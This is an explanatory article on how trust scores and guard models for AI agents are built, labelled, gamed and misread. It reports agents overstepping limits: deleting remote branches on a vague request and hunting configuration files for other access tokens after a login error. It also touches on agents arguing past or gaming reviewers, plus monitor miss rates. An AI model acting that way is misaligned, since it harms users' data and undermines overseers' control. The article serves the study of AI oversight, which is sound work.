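# Learned trust scores for AI agents: how they are trained, gamed and misread

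## What a trust score for an AI agent is

A trust score is a number that estimates how far a person or organisation can rely on an AI agent, or on one of its actions. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task by using software tools, for example to run commands, edit files, query databases or make payments. Companies that deploy agents use trust scores to decide which actions need a person's approval. Some scores come from a formula whose weights an engineer chose, and others come from a model trained on records of what agents did.

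### Action, run and agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log in which a user asked its coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a code repository, stored locally on the programmer's machine or remotely on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. Auto mode, a feature that checks Claude Code's actions in place of a human approver, would block the command.

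A score could rate the command, the whole task or the agent. An action is one step an agent takes that can affect something outside it, usually a call to a software tool. An action score here estimates whether the delete command is acceptable. A run is the whole sequence of actions and results in one task (papers also call it a trajectory). A run score has to reflect the combined effect of the steps, because steps such as listing branches and writing a search pattern are harmless on their own. An agent score covers an agent's history over many runs, which here means how often it has deleted something it should have left alone across hundreds of clean-ups.

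These scores can conflict. An agent with a spotless record over the past year can still issue a disastrous command, and anyone who checked only the agent score would allow it.

All of them are in use. Claude Code's auto mode checks single actions before they execute. When the main agent hands part of a task to a subagent, auto mode also reviews the subagent's full action history before its results go back. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had a model give whole sessions a run score for harm from 0 to 10, with higher scores being worse. A 0 meant something fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file, and a 7 meant damage like deleting rows from a production database. Microsoft (2026) offers an agent score, from 0 to 1,000, in an open-source toolkit.

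### Scorers, labels and errors

The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and decides what it may do. The scorer is the model or formula that produces the score. A learned scorer needs a behaviour log, a stored record of the agent's runs that includes the permissions it asked for, the refusals it met and the outcomes. It also needs labels, which are verdicts, such as "unacceptable", that a person or program attaches to logged actions or runs. For the branch deletion, the label might come from an employee who refused the command at the time or from a reviewer who found it afterwards. Anthropic gathered 52 real cases of overreach from these two sources.

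A scorer's false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through. For auto mode, Anthropic reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and a miss rate of 17% on the 52 cases. The miss rate is imprecise because it is based on so few cases, and it may be too low because Anthropic tuned part of the scorer on the same cases.

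The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are unacceptable. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are unacceptable. A scorer with Anthropic's error rates would catch about 8 of them and raise about 40 false alarms, so roughly five flags in six would be wrong. If 1,000 in 10,000 were unacceptable, nearly every flag from the same scorer would be right.

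### Trust, identity and capability

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several things that people commonly call trust. Trustworthiness is the property of an agent that makes relying on it warranted. Trust is the attitude of the person who relies on it, and trusting behaviour is what that person then does, such as switching off approval prompts.

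The Trust Game, a standard experiment in behavioural economics, measures trust and trustworthiness separately. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses a version in which one player sends part of a $10 stake to another, the amount triples, and the receiver chooses how much to return. If the first player sends $5 and the second returns $6 of the resulting $15, the $5 measures the first player's trust and the ratio 6/15, or 0.4, measures the second player's trustworthiness. Either measure can be high while the other is low. Everett and colleagues caution that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do, which makes the game an awkward test of an AI, but the distinction between trust and trustworthiness still holds.

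People's stated trust in an AI can also differ from how they behave towards it. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted their judgements about equally on advice from either. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often during complex tasks. Approval clicks alone would be a poor measure of how much those users trust the agent.

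A trust score estimates how trustworthy an AI agent is, and people use it to help decide how much to trust the agent. Everett and colleagues stress that a system can appear trustworthy when it isn't, and a wrong score on a dashboard can create that appearance. Some philosophers hold that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because trust requires a party capable of good will. Their view doesn't undermine trust scores, which estimate only whether reliance is warranted.

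A trust score is separate from proof of identity. A cryptographic certificate can establish which agent is making a request and who is responsible for it, but it doesn't show how the agent has behaved. For this reason, *ATTP* (Sharif, 2026) adds a trust check on top of identity, though it is an individual's protocol proposal and not an adopted standard. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), another individual draft, gives the example of an agent with a strongly verified identity and a trust score of 0.30 out of 1. Microsoft's toolkit also separates the two. A program first creates an agent's identity, then in another step requires a score of at least 700 from the agent at the other end.

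A trust score also differs from a capability benchmark, which measures whether an agent can complete a set of tasks. The agent in the branch example was capable enough to find the remote branches, match them and write a valid delete command, but it lacked the authority to delete them. Another agent in Anthropic's incident log hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which was both resourceful and alarming. As Everett and colleagues observe, a system can be "highly capable but deceptive", or well-meaning but unreliable, and a benchmark of finished tasks would not reveal the difference.

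### Fixed rules, weighted formulas and learned scorers

A fixed rule can decide what an agent may do without a score. Claude Code, for example, always lets the agent read files and search text, because those tools cannot change anything. A rule gives the same result every time, and an operator can read it and predict what it will do. But it matches the form of a command and misses the circumstances. Sending code to a repository is routine if the repository belongs to the team, but a leak if it is public. Users also write rules that are far too broad. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

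A hand-weighted formula combines several measurements into one number. Sharif's draft rates an agent from 0 to 100 on each of five measures: whether its code matches its declared specification, how many of its past actions succeeded, how consistently it behaves, how long it has been in service, and how few anomalies it has on record. Each counts for 20%, before bonuses and penalties. Sharif stipulates these weights, but implementers may change them as long as none exceeds 40%. Many published scores for whole agents are built this way. Their weights are someone's opinion about what matters, even though the scores look like measurements.

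A learned scorer, in the strict sense, is a model trained on labelled behaviour logs. The term also loosely covers a general language model that applies written criteria to an agent's actions. Auto mode is an example of this looser kind. A Claude model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, compares the proposed action with more than twenty written grounds for blocking, and returns a yes or a no, which is the coarsest possible score. Learned scorers mostly score single actions.

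OpenAI has a comparable feature for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". The reviewing model can consider context that no rule anticipates, but nobody can guarantee its verdict. Both companies therefore apply hard limits first and send only the remaining actions to the model.

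### Why operators want scores

Agents take more actions than people can check. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the agent may work freely. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user with a request for approval, but a reviewing model handled them instead. It approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask.

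When people are asked to approve an agent's actions, they nearly always do. Anthropic first reported an acceptance rate of 93% in Claude Code, and by August 2026 it reported 97%, with developers facing dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. The company takes this as a sign that developers click by reflex. The high rate alone is weak evidence of that, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's reviewing model, whose approvals can't be explained by boredom, approved 99% of the requests it saw.

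In a more telling experiment, commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic sells auto mode, and the testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so careful engineers guarding their own systems may well do better. Those limits don't explain the decline within a session as easily, because the early and late rates come from testers working under the same conditions.

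### Where the idea comes from

Trust scores are older than AI agents. In 1994, Stephen Marsh's doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling formalised trust as something a program could compute, and the field of computational trust grew out of work of this kind. One school within it treats trust as the probability that another party will do something on which one's welfare depends. Online marketplaces brought a simpler version to the public, with ratings that help buyers avoid dishonest sellers. Hood invokes the model of credit scores, where bureaus gather evidence from many sources and sell a number to lenders. The comparison is useful partly because it shows how agents differ from borrowers. A loan ends in repayment or default, which supplies a clear label without extra work, but many of an agent's actions have no such clear outcome. The borrower is also the same person from one loan to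 the next, whereas an agent's maker can replace the model inside it overnight.

### The case for relying on a learned score

An operator who lets a learned score decide what an agent may do depends on seven premises.

1. The labels track trustworthiness. A scorer reproduces the verdicts in its training data, whatever those verdicts measured. If the labels are users' clicks on "approve", and users approve 97% of prompts, the scorer mostly learns what people click through.
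2. A model can apply the labels to new actions. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode had let through, the model had usually recognised the danger. Its mistake was to treat something the user had said earlier as consent.
3. An agent's past predicts its future. A record belongs to one combination of model, instructions and tools. Change any of these and the record describes a predecessor.
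4. An operator can read the number as a risk. This requires calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the actions to which a scorer gives a 5% chance of being unacceptable, about 5% should turn out to be so. A score of 700 out of 1,000 has no such meaning until somebody checks it against outcomes.
5. Thresholds fit the stakes. A threshold is the score at which the operator lets an action through, and a scratch file and a production database call for different ones.
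6. Agents and their makers do not change their conduct merely to raise the score. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from auto mode's classifier so that the agent cannot argue its way past it, and OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game its reviewer.
7. Operators stay alert. In Anthropic's experiment auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers, who were working without it, refused only 6 of those 116.

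Not every use needs all seven premises. The third matters mainly for agent scores, since an action scorer can judge a delete command without knowing who issued it. An operator who uses scores only to decide which logged runs to review first needs riskier runs to rank higher, but doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Every use of a learned score depends on the first premise, because if the labels measure the wrong thing, a better model will only reproduce that error more accurately.

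## What behaviour logs record and which labels a model learns from

The first premise, that the labels track trustworthiness, can fail either because the log leaves out what made the action right or wrong, or because the label measures something other than trustworthiness.

### What a log contains and what it lacks

The following excerpt is fictional. A user has asked a coding agent to reproduce a customer's billing error on a test server. The fields resemble those that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can export to a company's monitoring system when the recording of command details is switched on.

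| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | User prompt | 74 characters, text redacted |
| 10:02:40 | Permission decision | Copy customer table from live database to a temporary folder: accept, source: settings rule |
| 10:02:52 | Result | Success, 11 seconds |
| 10:03:20 | Permission decision | Upload customer file to test server: accept, source: user |
| 10:03:27 | Result | Success, 6 seconds |
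| 10:05:02 | Permission decision | Delete old test database: reject, source: user |
| 10:05:48 | Permission decision | Run billing tests: accept, source: settings rule |
| 10:06:31 | Result | Success, 42 seconds |

The log records the order of events, the commands, and whether each command ended without an error. It also records whether each decision came from a settings rule, a hook (a script the operator attaches to the agent) or the user. No result follows the refusal at 10:05:02 because Claude Code writes a result only for commands that ran.

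The log doesn't record the user's intent or any authorisation given elsewhere. Claude Code redacts prompts by default, and even the full prompt might be only "reproduce the billing bug on the test server", which doesn't specify whether real customer records may be copied there. A manager may have approved the copy by email that morning, or company policy may forbid it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that auto mode may let risky actions through when the user's intent is ambiguous or the agent knows too little about its environment.

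The log also doesn't record later harm. If somebody finds the customer file in the temporary folder a month later and leaks it, the two commands that put it there still count as successes. No row shows that the agent never deleted the file, because a log records only events.

Model providers often see even less than this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 individual tool calls by customers' agents, but the company had no reliable way to link them into whole runs. It couldn't tell whether cryptocurrency trades were real or simulated, or whether a person later reviewed an action. It believes many apparent data thefts were security evaluations, so anyone labelling those calls from the log alone could mark an authorised test as a crime.

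### Nine candidate labels

Operators have several sources of labels, and most of them exist for some other purpose. The delays below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Label | What it measures | How often it occurs | Delay | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or refusal | Whether a user let the action proceed | At every permission prompt, but with few refusals | None | Users click by reflex, or refuse for reasons unrelated to harm |
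| Blocked call or policy violation | The verdict of an existing control | Whenever the control objects | None | It repeats the control's mistakes |
| Task success | Whether the result passes a check | On most benchmark tasks, less often in real work | Minutes | Unsafe work can pass |
| Acceptance of the output | Whether the recipient kept the result | Once per piece of work | Minutes to weeks | The recipient sees the result and not the steps |
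| User interruption | Whether the user stopped the agent midway | In a minority of turns | Seconds to minutes | Most common reasons have nothing to do with harm |
| Confirmed incident | Harm or overreach that somebody investigated | Very rarely | Days to months | Undiscovered harm passes for good conduct |
| Synthetic or staged bad run | A failure that a designer planned | As often as the designer pays for it | None | Real failures may look different |
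| Verdict by another model | That model's reading of the log | On any action or run | Seconds | The model has blind spots and sees only the log |
| Rating by another agent | Whether a counterpart was satisfied | Only where agents deal with each other | Until the exchange ends | The counterpart may be mistaken or partial |

Approvals are easy to collect because the software already records them, but they far outnumber refusals. At Claude Code's 97% approval rate, a scorer that always predicted "approve" would nearly always match the label but never flag a bad action. In the excerpt, a settings rule produced two of the three acceptances, and an engineer who counted them as human approvals would train the scorer on actions that nobody had considered. Refusals are more informative, but the log doesn't record the reasons for them. The user who refused to delete the old test database may have seen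 a danger, or may have wanted to keep the data until Friday.

Blocks occur often enough to train on in some settings. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a denial by auto mode in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, although this is an anecdote on a vendor's page. A scorer trained on blocks learns to imitate the control that produced them. This suits an operator who wants a cheaper copy of the control, but the scorer can't reveal where the control is wrong.

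Task success is easy to use as a label because software tests can supply it automatically, and at least one toolkit counts it as compliance. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, checked this label directly with SusVibes, a benchmark that gives coding agents real software tasks and tests the function and safety of their code separately. Among runs that passed the functional tests, 75.82% of those by an agent built on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 80.77% of those by one built on GLM-5.3 failed the safety tests. A scorer trained on functional success would treat all these runs as good. The share may be lower in ordinary work, since SusVibes was designed to measure security failures, but the result shows that a finished task cannot be assumed to be safe.

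Acceptance by the recipient has a similar weakness. Claude Code counts the file edits that users accept or reject and the code changes they commit. In the fictional log, an engineer who received a working reproduction of the billing error would accept it without ever hearing about the customer file.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest that interruptions are a poor indicator of trouble. New users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. If each interruption counted against the agent, the same agent would look nearly twice as bad with experienced users. Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Others had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next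 step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). None of these reasons is a report of harm, but they cover only about two-thirds of the sample.

Confirmed incidents come closest to what an operator wants to know, but Anthropic had only 52 real cases for its test of auto mode. A set that small can be enough to identify a bad scorer, but it is hardly enough to train a good one. It also over-represents harm that is easy to notice, because people complain about a deleted branch within the hour but may never report a forgotten customer file.

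Verdicts by another model avoid the shortage, but their quality depends heavily on the question. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to sort 947,383 steps of agents' work into categories such as planning, reasoning and executing, and compared its labels with a human annotator's on 56 steps. Pooled over all categories, Cohen's kappa was 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotator labelled 13 steps as involving memory, and the model labelled none that way. With one annotator and 56 steps, the comparison can't show how much of the disagreement came from the model's errors, since two people might also have disagreed.

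Feng and colleagues asked a model a narrower question, whether two descriptions refer to the same required action, and human reviewers agreed with 95.0% of its answers in a balanced sample of 400. An operator therefore has to check a model's accuracy on the specific question the labels will answer. The errors may also be mostly of one kind. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications of customers' tool calls by hand, Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported none. A scorer trained on such labels would treat some agents as supervised when they were not.

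Ratings by other agents measure satisfaction with an exchange. A purchasing agent may rate a selling agent highly for a quick delivery without seeing how the seller handled its customers' data. The rater is also an AI system that may not be trustworthy, so an operator needs some reason to trust it before relying on its ratings.

The plentiful labels mostly measure convenience, usefulness or agreement with an existing control, while the label closest to harm is rare and arrives late. Synthetic runs and model verdicts can fill the gap in training, but operators still need confirmed incidents to test whether the resulting score is related to real misconduct. An operator therefore has to establish the first premise for each label and each use.

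### The missing outcome of a blocked action

The deletion that the user refused at 10:05:02 might have destroyed a colleague's work or cleared out a database that nobody needed. The log can't show which, because the deletion never happened. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

The standard example is bail. A judge who releases a defendant finds out whether the defendant returns to court, but a judge who refuses bail never finds out what the defendant would have done. Lenders face the same gap, since they see defaults only among applicants who received a loan. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) states the bail version formally. In the equivalent for agents, D is 1 if an action goes ahead and 0 if a control blocks it, and Y is 1 if the action causes harm and 0 if it doesn't:

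Y = 0 or 1 if D = 1

Y = not observed if D = 0

Whoever prepares the training data must decide how to treat blocked actions, whose outcomes are never observed. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions and a control blocks 100. Of the 900 that go ahead, 9 cause damage. Of the 100 blocked, 40 would have caused damage, though nobody can see this. The true harm rate is 4.9%, and each simple way of treating the blocked actions gives a different estimate.

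| Treatment of blocked actions | Apparent harm rate | What the scorer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 9 in 900 (1.0%) | Deletions are nearly always safe |
| Count them all as harmful | 109 in 1,000 (10.9%) | To imitate the control, including its 60 false alarms |
| Count them all as harmless | 9 in 1,000 (0.9%) | The actions that the control stopped are the safest of all |

The last treatment can happen by accident if a database stores "no damage reported" as a zero. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) evaluates five more careful treatments with three machine-learning models on Pennsylvania court data. It also considers whether each is legally legitimate, since every treatment assumes something about how detained people would have behaved if released.

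Leaving out the blocked cases also distorts what the scorer learns about the allowed ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that judges probably act on private information missing from the data. An engineer who reviews deletions may likewise know which databases are obsolete and approve only those deletions. They turn out well because of her knowledge, but a scorer trained only on the commands and their outcomes learns that such commands are safe. Once it replaces her, it approves deletions that she would have stopped.

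The same gap affects testing. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve. If a new scorer would allow an action that the old control blocked, the log has no outcome to show which was right.

An operator can get some of the missing outcomes from a random audit, in which a small random share of flagged actions go ahead and the operator records what happens. This gives direct evidence about the control's false alarms, but it deliberately allows harm, so it makes sense only for reversible actions. An expert can instead review a random sample of blocked actions without running them, which is safer but produces an opinion rather than an outcome.

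Audits of allowed actions are slow for a different reason, which is that few of those actions should have been blocked. If 10 in 10,000 actions are unacceptable and the error rates are those Anthropic reports for auto mode, a reviewer would have to read nearly 6,000 allowed actions, on average, to find one that should have been blocked.

Unlike a court, an engineer can stage a test of what would have happened, by restoring a copy of the test database, running the refused deletion there and seeing what disappears. Building faithful copies takes time and money, and the test shows only the technical effect, not whether a colleague needed the data or whether somebody had authorised the deletion.

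Two further remedies come from bail research and are less suited to AI agents. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies that use the nearly random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Lenient judges release some defendants of the kind that strict judges detain, so researchers can observe the outcomes of those cases. A company could likewise send permission requests to random approvers, but coding agents usually ask their own user.

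The other remedy fills in missing labels from agreement among experts. If several decision-makers consistently reject a type of case, the analyst assumes that it would have ended badly. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues for this because standard statistical corrections require every case to have some chance of release, and some defendants have none. Actions that an agent's hard limits always block likewise have no chance of going ahead. But agreement is informative only if the experts judge independently and carefully, so when a single model issues all the blocks, its consistency is not evidence that the blocked actions would have ended badly.

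### Harm by omission

An agent can leave a system unsafe even when every action it took was acceptable. Feng and colleagues use the word "obligation" for a safety-critical action that a run required and the agent never performed. In one of their real examples, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to add a "Remember me" option to Rdiffweb, an open-source backup manager. It changed the login code, passed the functional tests and stopped without adding a server-side check to reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie would keep working after it should have expired.

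To see how common such failures are, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read each unsafe SusVibes run and mark whether the failure involved a forbidden action, an unfulfilled obligation or both. Of the GLM-5.3 runs examined, 80.77% were unsafe, 30.00% contained forbidden actions and 56.92% contained unfulfilled obligations. A scorer that caught every forbidden action but no unfulfilled obligations would therefore have missed about 63% of the unsafe GLM-5.3 runs, and about 56% of those from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The division depends partly on wording, because a reviewer could also describe the missing expiry check as writing insecure login code. Under either description, a scorer that looks only for suspicious commands will miss it.

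Feng and colleagues then built a benchmark for guard models, models that monitor an agent for unsafe conduct. They ran agents based on four models on established coding tasks and obtained 5,684 usable runs. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out candidate runs and drafted a list of obligations for each. Two experienced software engineers independently reviewed the drafts. The engineers agreed on the complete list in 82.2% of cases, and either settled the rest by discussion or discarded them. The final benchmark has 120 runs with a total of 339 unfulfilled obligations and 120 runs with none.

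The task is to read a whole run and list what the agent failed to do. In the table, recall is the share of the 339 obligations that a model found. An exact match is a faulty run for which the model listed every obligation and nothing else. The last column gives the share of clean runs in which the model reported an obligation that didn't exist.

| Model | Recall | Exact match | False alarms on clean runs |
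|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% | 9.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.2% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3% | 0.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (guard model) | 5.6% | 0.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard model) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ObligationGuard (trained for the task) | 57.5% | 21.7% | 10.8% |

None of the 14 existing models found half of the obligations. The three guard models among them did worse than most of the general-purpose models, and Llama Guard 3 reported nothing on any run. The researchers attribute this partly to training that focuses on forbidden actions. Obligations were also harder to find in longer runs. Across five of the stronger models, average recall was 42.8% when at most four actions followed the first obligation, and 25.5% when more than sixteen did.

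ObligationGuard uses synthetic labels generated by GPT-5.6 Sol. The model first wrote 10,000 templates, each with a task, its safety requirements and the obligations that the run would leave unmet. In one template, an agent restores invoices from an encrypted backup and leaves behind an unencrypted working file. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote runs to fit the templates, so each label was set before its run was written. Training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 40,000 of these examples raised its recall from 15.3% to 57.5%. The same number of examples written without templates raised it only to 45.4%, which suggests that setting the label first produces better training data.

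This study used GPT-5.6 Sol at almost every stage, to select the benchmark's candidate runs, draft the annotations, write the training data and judge whether the models' answers matched. Human reviewers never saw obligations in the runs that GPT-5.6 Sol discarded during selection, so ObligationGuard may score well partly because it learned from the same model what counts as an obligation.

Another experiment partly addresses this concern because it used SusVibes' own tests. An agent built on Qwen3.8-27B attempted 186 tasks, and just before it finished each one, a guard model read the run and listed what remained to be done. Without this help, 6.5% of the solutions passed both the functional and the safety tests. A simple reminder to recheck for safety problems raised the figure to 8.1%, advice from Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 12.4%, and advice from ObligationGuard raised it to 15.1%. Nearly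 all of the additional passes with ObligationGuard were solutions that had already worked but had been unsafe.

Omissions are hard to label when a trust score rates individual actions, because an omission belongs to the whole run and the log contains no action to attach the label to. One workaround is to treat the agent's decision to stop as an action and score it, as the experiment with Qwen3.8-27B in effect did.

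### What public runs can label

An operator without a long log might turn to public data. Zhao and colleagues assembled 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks that publish their agents' complete records. The runs cover tasks such as software engineering, web use and customer dialogue. They were looking for stable differences in how models behave, but a corpus this large could also be used to train scorers.

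The researchers kept 27,803 runs, and poor quality explains only part of the reduction. They removed 63,485 runs by models outside their target group, such as intermediate versions from training. They also removed 18,294 records that had a result but no run, leaving a label with nothing to learn from, and tens of thousands of runs that were too short. These and smaller exclusions left 213,796 runs. The largest single cut came later, when the researchers dropped 151,944 usable runs to limit the cost of annotation, keeping at most 30 for each combination of model, task and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions).

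The sample also balanced successful and failed runs where outcomes were available. Its failure rate therefore reflects the sampling, and a scorer that used it as the base rate would misestimate how often agents fail in practice.

Benchmarks can provide labels for task success, because most have a way to check the answer. The corpus also supports labels for kinds of behaviour, although model and human annotators agreed only weakly, and it allows comparisons of many models on the same task. It is much less useful for labelling authorisation, acceptance or delayed harm. A benchmark task ends with the run, so no customer can report a problem found later. The corpus also can't supply agents' ratings of one another, because the researchers excluded runs in which several agents worked together.

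A trait's name can make such data look more relevant to trust than they are. Zhao and colleagues derived six traits from the runs and called one of them "responsible". A model scores high on it by using collaborative, polite wording, such as "we", "please" and "thanks". The trait correlated negatively with task success (r = −0.31), and nothing in its definition concerns safety. An operator who included it in a trust score because of its name would be rewarding models for polite wording.

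One source in the corpus, MALT, does address misconduct. Neev Parikh and Hjalmar Wijk published this dataset in 2025 through the evaluation organisation METR. It collects behaviour that threatens the integrity of evaluations, some natural and some prompted by the researchers. MALT contributed 7,179 runs, about 2% of the total, and 893 of them reached the final sample.

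## How a model scores an action or a whole run

The second premise is that a model can apply the labels to new actions. A behaviour log holds verdicts only on past actions, but the operator needs a score for the action the agent is about to take. To produce one, an engineer can train a classifier on labelled actions, give a general language model written criteria, or measure how far the agent has departed from its past behaviour.

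### A classifier trained on labelled actions

The classifier's input is a description of the proposed action and its circumstances. In *ToolSafe* (2026), a guard model receives the user's request, the interaction history, descriptions of the available tools and the agent's planned call, then returns a safety rating for that call.

Logistic regression, an old statistical method, is simple enough to show by hand how a model gets from such an input to a verdict. Suppose an engineer describes each action by three yes-or-no features: whether it is irreversible, whether it affects a shared system, and whether the user named its target. Each feature counts as 1 or 0, and the model multiplies it by a weight and adds the results. With invented weights, the sum might be:

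z = −5 + 3 × irreversible + 2.5 × shared − 3 × named

The model then converts the sum into a probability that the action is unacceptable:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For the agent that tried to delete remote branches after a vague request to "clean up old branches", z is 0.5 and p is 0.62. If the user had named the remote branches, z would be −2.5 and p would be 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, the operator's system would block the first deletion and allow the second.

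To set the weights, the engineer first computes a loss for each labelled action: −ln(p) if the label is "unacceptable" and −ln(1 − p) if it is "acceptable". The loss is much larger for a confident error than for a hesitant prediction. For an unacceptable action, a p of 0.62 gives a loss of 0.47, while a p of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. If an employee refused the branch deletion, one step might add 0.04 to the constant and to each of the two weights that applied, which raises p from 0.62 to 0.65. Thousands of such steps over thousands of labelled actions produce the final weights.

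The model can score actions that weren't in its training data. For example, it would also give a p of 0.65 to the deletion of a shared database that the user hadn't named, because the features are the same. But it gives the same score to any two actions whose features match, even if one destroys a week's work and the other removes an empty folder.

Guard models use a language model to read the text itself instead of relying on hand-picked features, but the loss works in the same way. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes how the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained small language models (4 to 8 billion parameters) to give the correct label, "safe" or "unsafe", a higher probability.

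A model that reads the text can still have difficulty taking circumstances into account. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a guard model that inspects each tool call before it runs, and analyses all 575 of its errors on a group of fixed test sets. There were 307 false alarms, mostly because the model gave too much weight to a sensitive tool or a suspicious context. In 79 of them, the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely. The 268 misses had more varied causes. In 47, the model misunderstood what a tool did or failed to recognise a malicious use of it. Many others required the model to connect the user's intent, the agent's authority and the later consequences across several steps.

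### A general model with written criteria

An operator without enough labels can describe unacceptable conduct in a prompt and ask a general language model to apply the description. The quality of the score then depends on the prompt. *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), by the British AI safety company Apollo Research, measures how much each part of a prompt contributes. It starts from a prompt of about 281 lines that asks for a run score from 1 to 10. The version for exposed passwords and access keys tells the model to describe the context, separate the agent's actions from text the user pasted in, and list every place a key appears. The model then scores the run by how many people could get an exposed key.

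Apollo Research tested the prompt on 1,094 runs covering five kinds of failure, with three models. On average, the models' scores differed from the reference scores by 0.98 points. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the runs in the same order, was 0.83. The models did best on unauthorised deletions, where the average error was 0.62 points, and worst on a broad category of safety and security problems, where it was 1.36. Apollo Research then removed parts of the prompt one at a time.

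| Part removed | Change in average error | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write out the reasoning | +0.25 | −0.073 |
| Description of each level from 1 to 10 | +0.08 | +0.003 |
| Worked example | +0.05 | +0.007 |
| Lists of acceptable and unacceptable conduct | −0.03 | +0.005 |

Changes smaller than about 0.04 in the error or 0.05 in the correlation could be noise. Without the level descriptions, the models still ranked the runs in nearly the same order but gave them different scores. This matters to an operator who blocks everything that scores above 7, but hardly affects one who reviews the worst runs first.

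A more elaborate arrangement of models produced the reference scores, so the average error measures agreement between models rather than accuracy in judging harm. Apollo Research acknowledges this circularity, noting that removing the scale was bound to increase the error because the scale had helped produce the reference scores.

A prompted model can also give different verdicts on the same action. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, runs each test case for its action classifier several times. When the classifier allows the same action six times and blocks it four times, the company usually finds that the policy or the prompt was too vague.

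Anthropic also used a prompted model in its February 2026 study of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents. Claude rated each call's risk from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). It also rated autonomy, giving low scores to agents that seemed to be following explicit instructions and high scores to those operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

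| Group of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden backdoors to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most calls were low-risk, while autonomy varied more widely. Anthropic treats the scores as "comparative indicators rather than precise measurements". It gave Claude no strict criteria for each level so that Claude could consider factors nobody had anticipated, and it accepts that a single score therefore means little in absolute terms. Apollo Research's results are consistent with this, since its models ranked the runs in the same order without the level descriptions.

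Even the comparisons have limits, because Claude rated each call without seeing the rest of the run and couldn't tell real work from a test. A group with a low average score may also contain a few dangerous calls. A trust score would have to reflect the requester's authority as well as the risk. Retrieving a medical record, for example, carries risk even when a doctor with the authority to ask for it has done so.

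### The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

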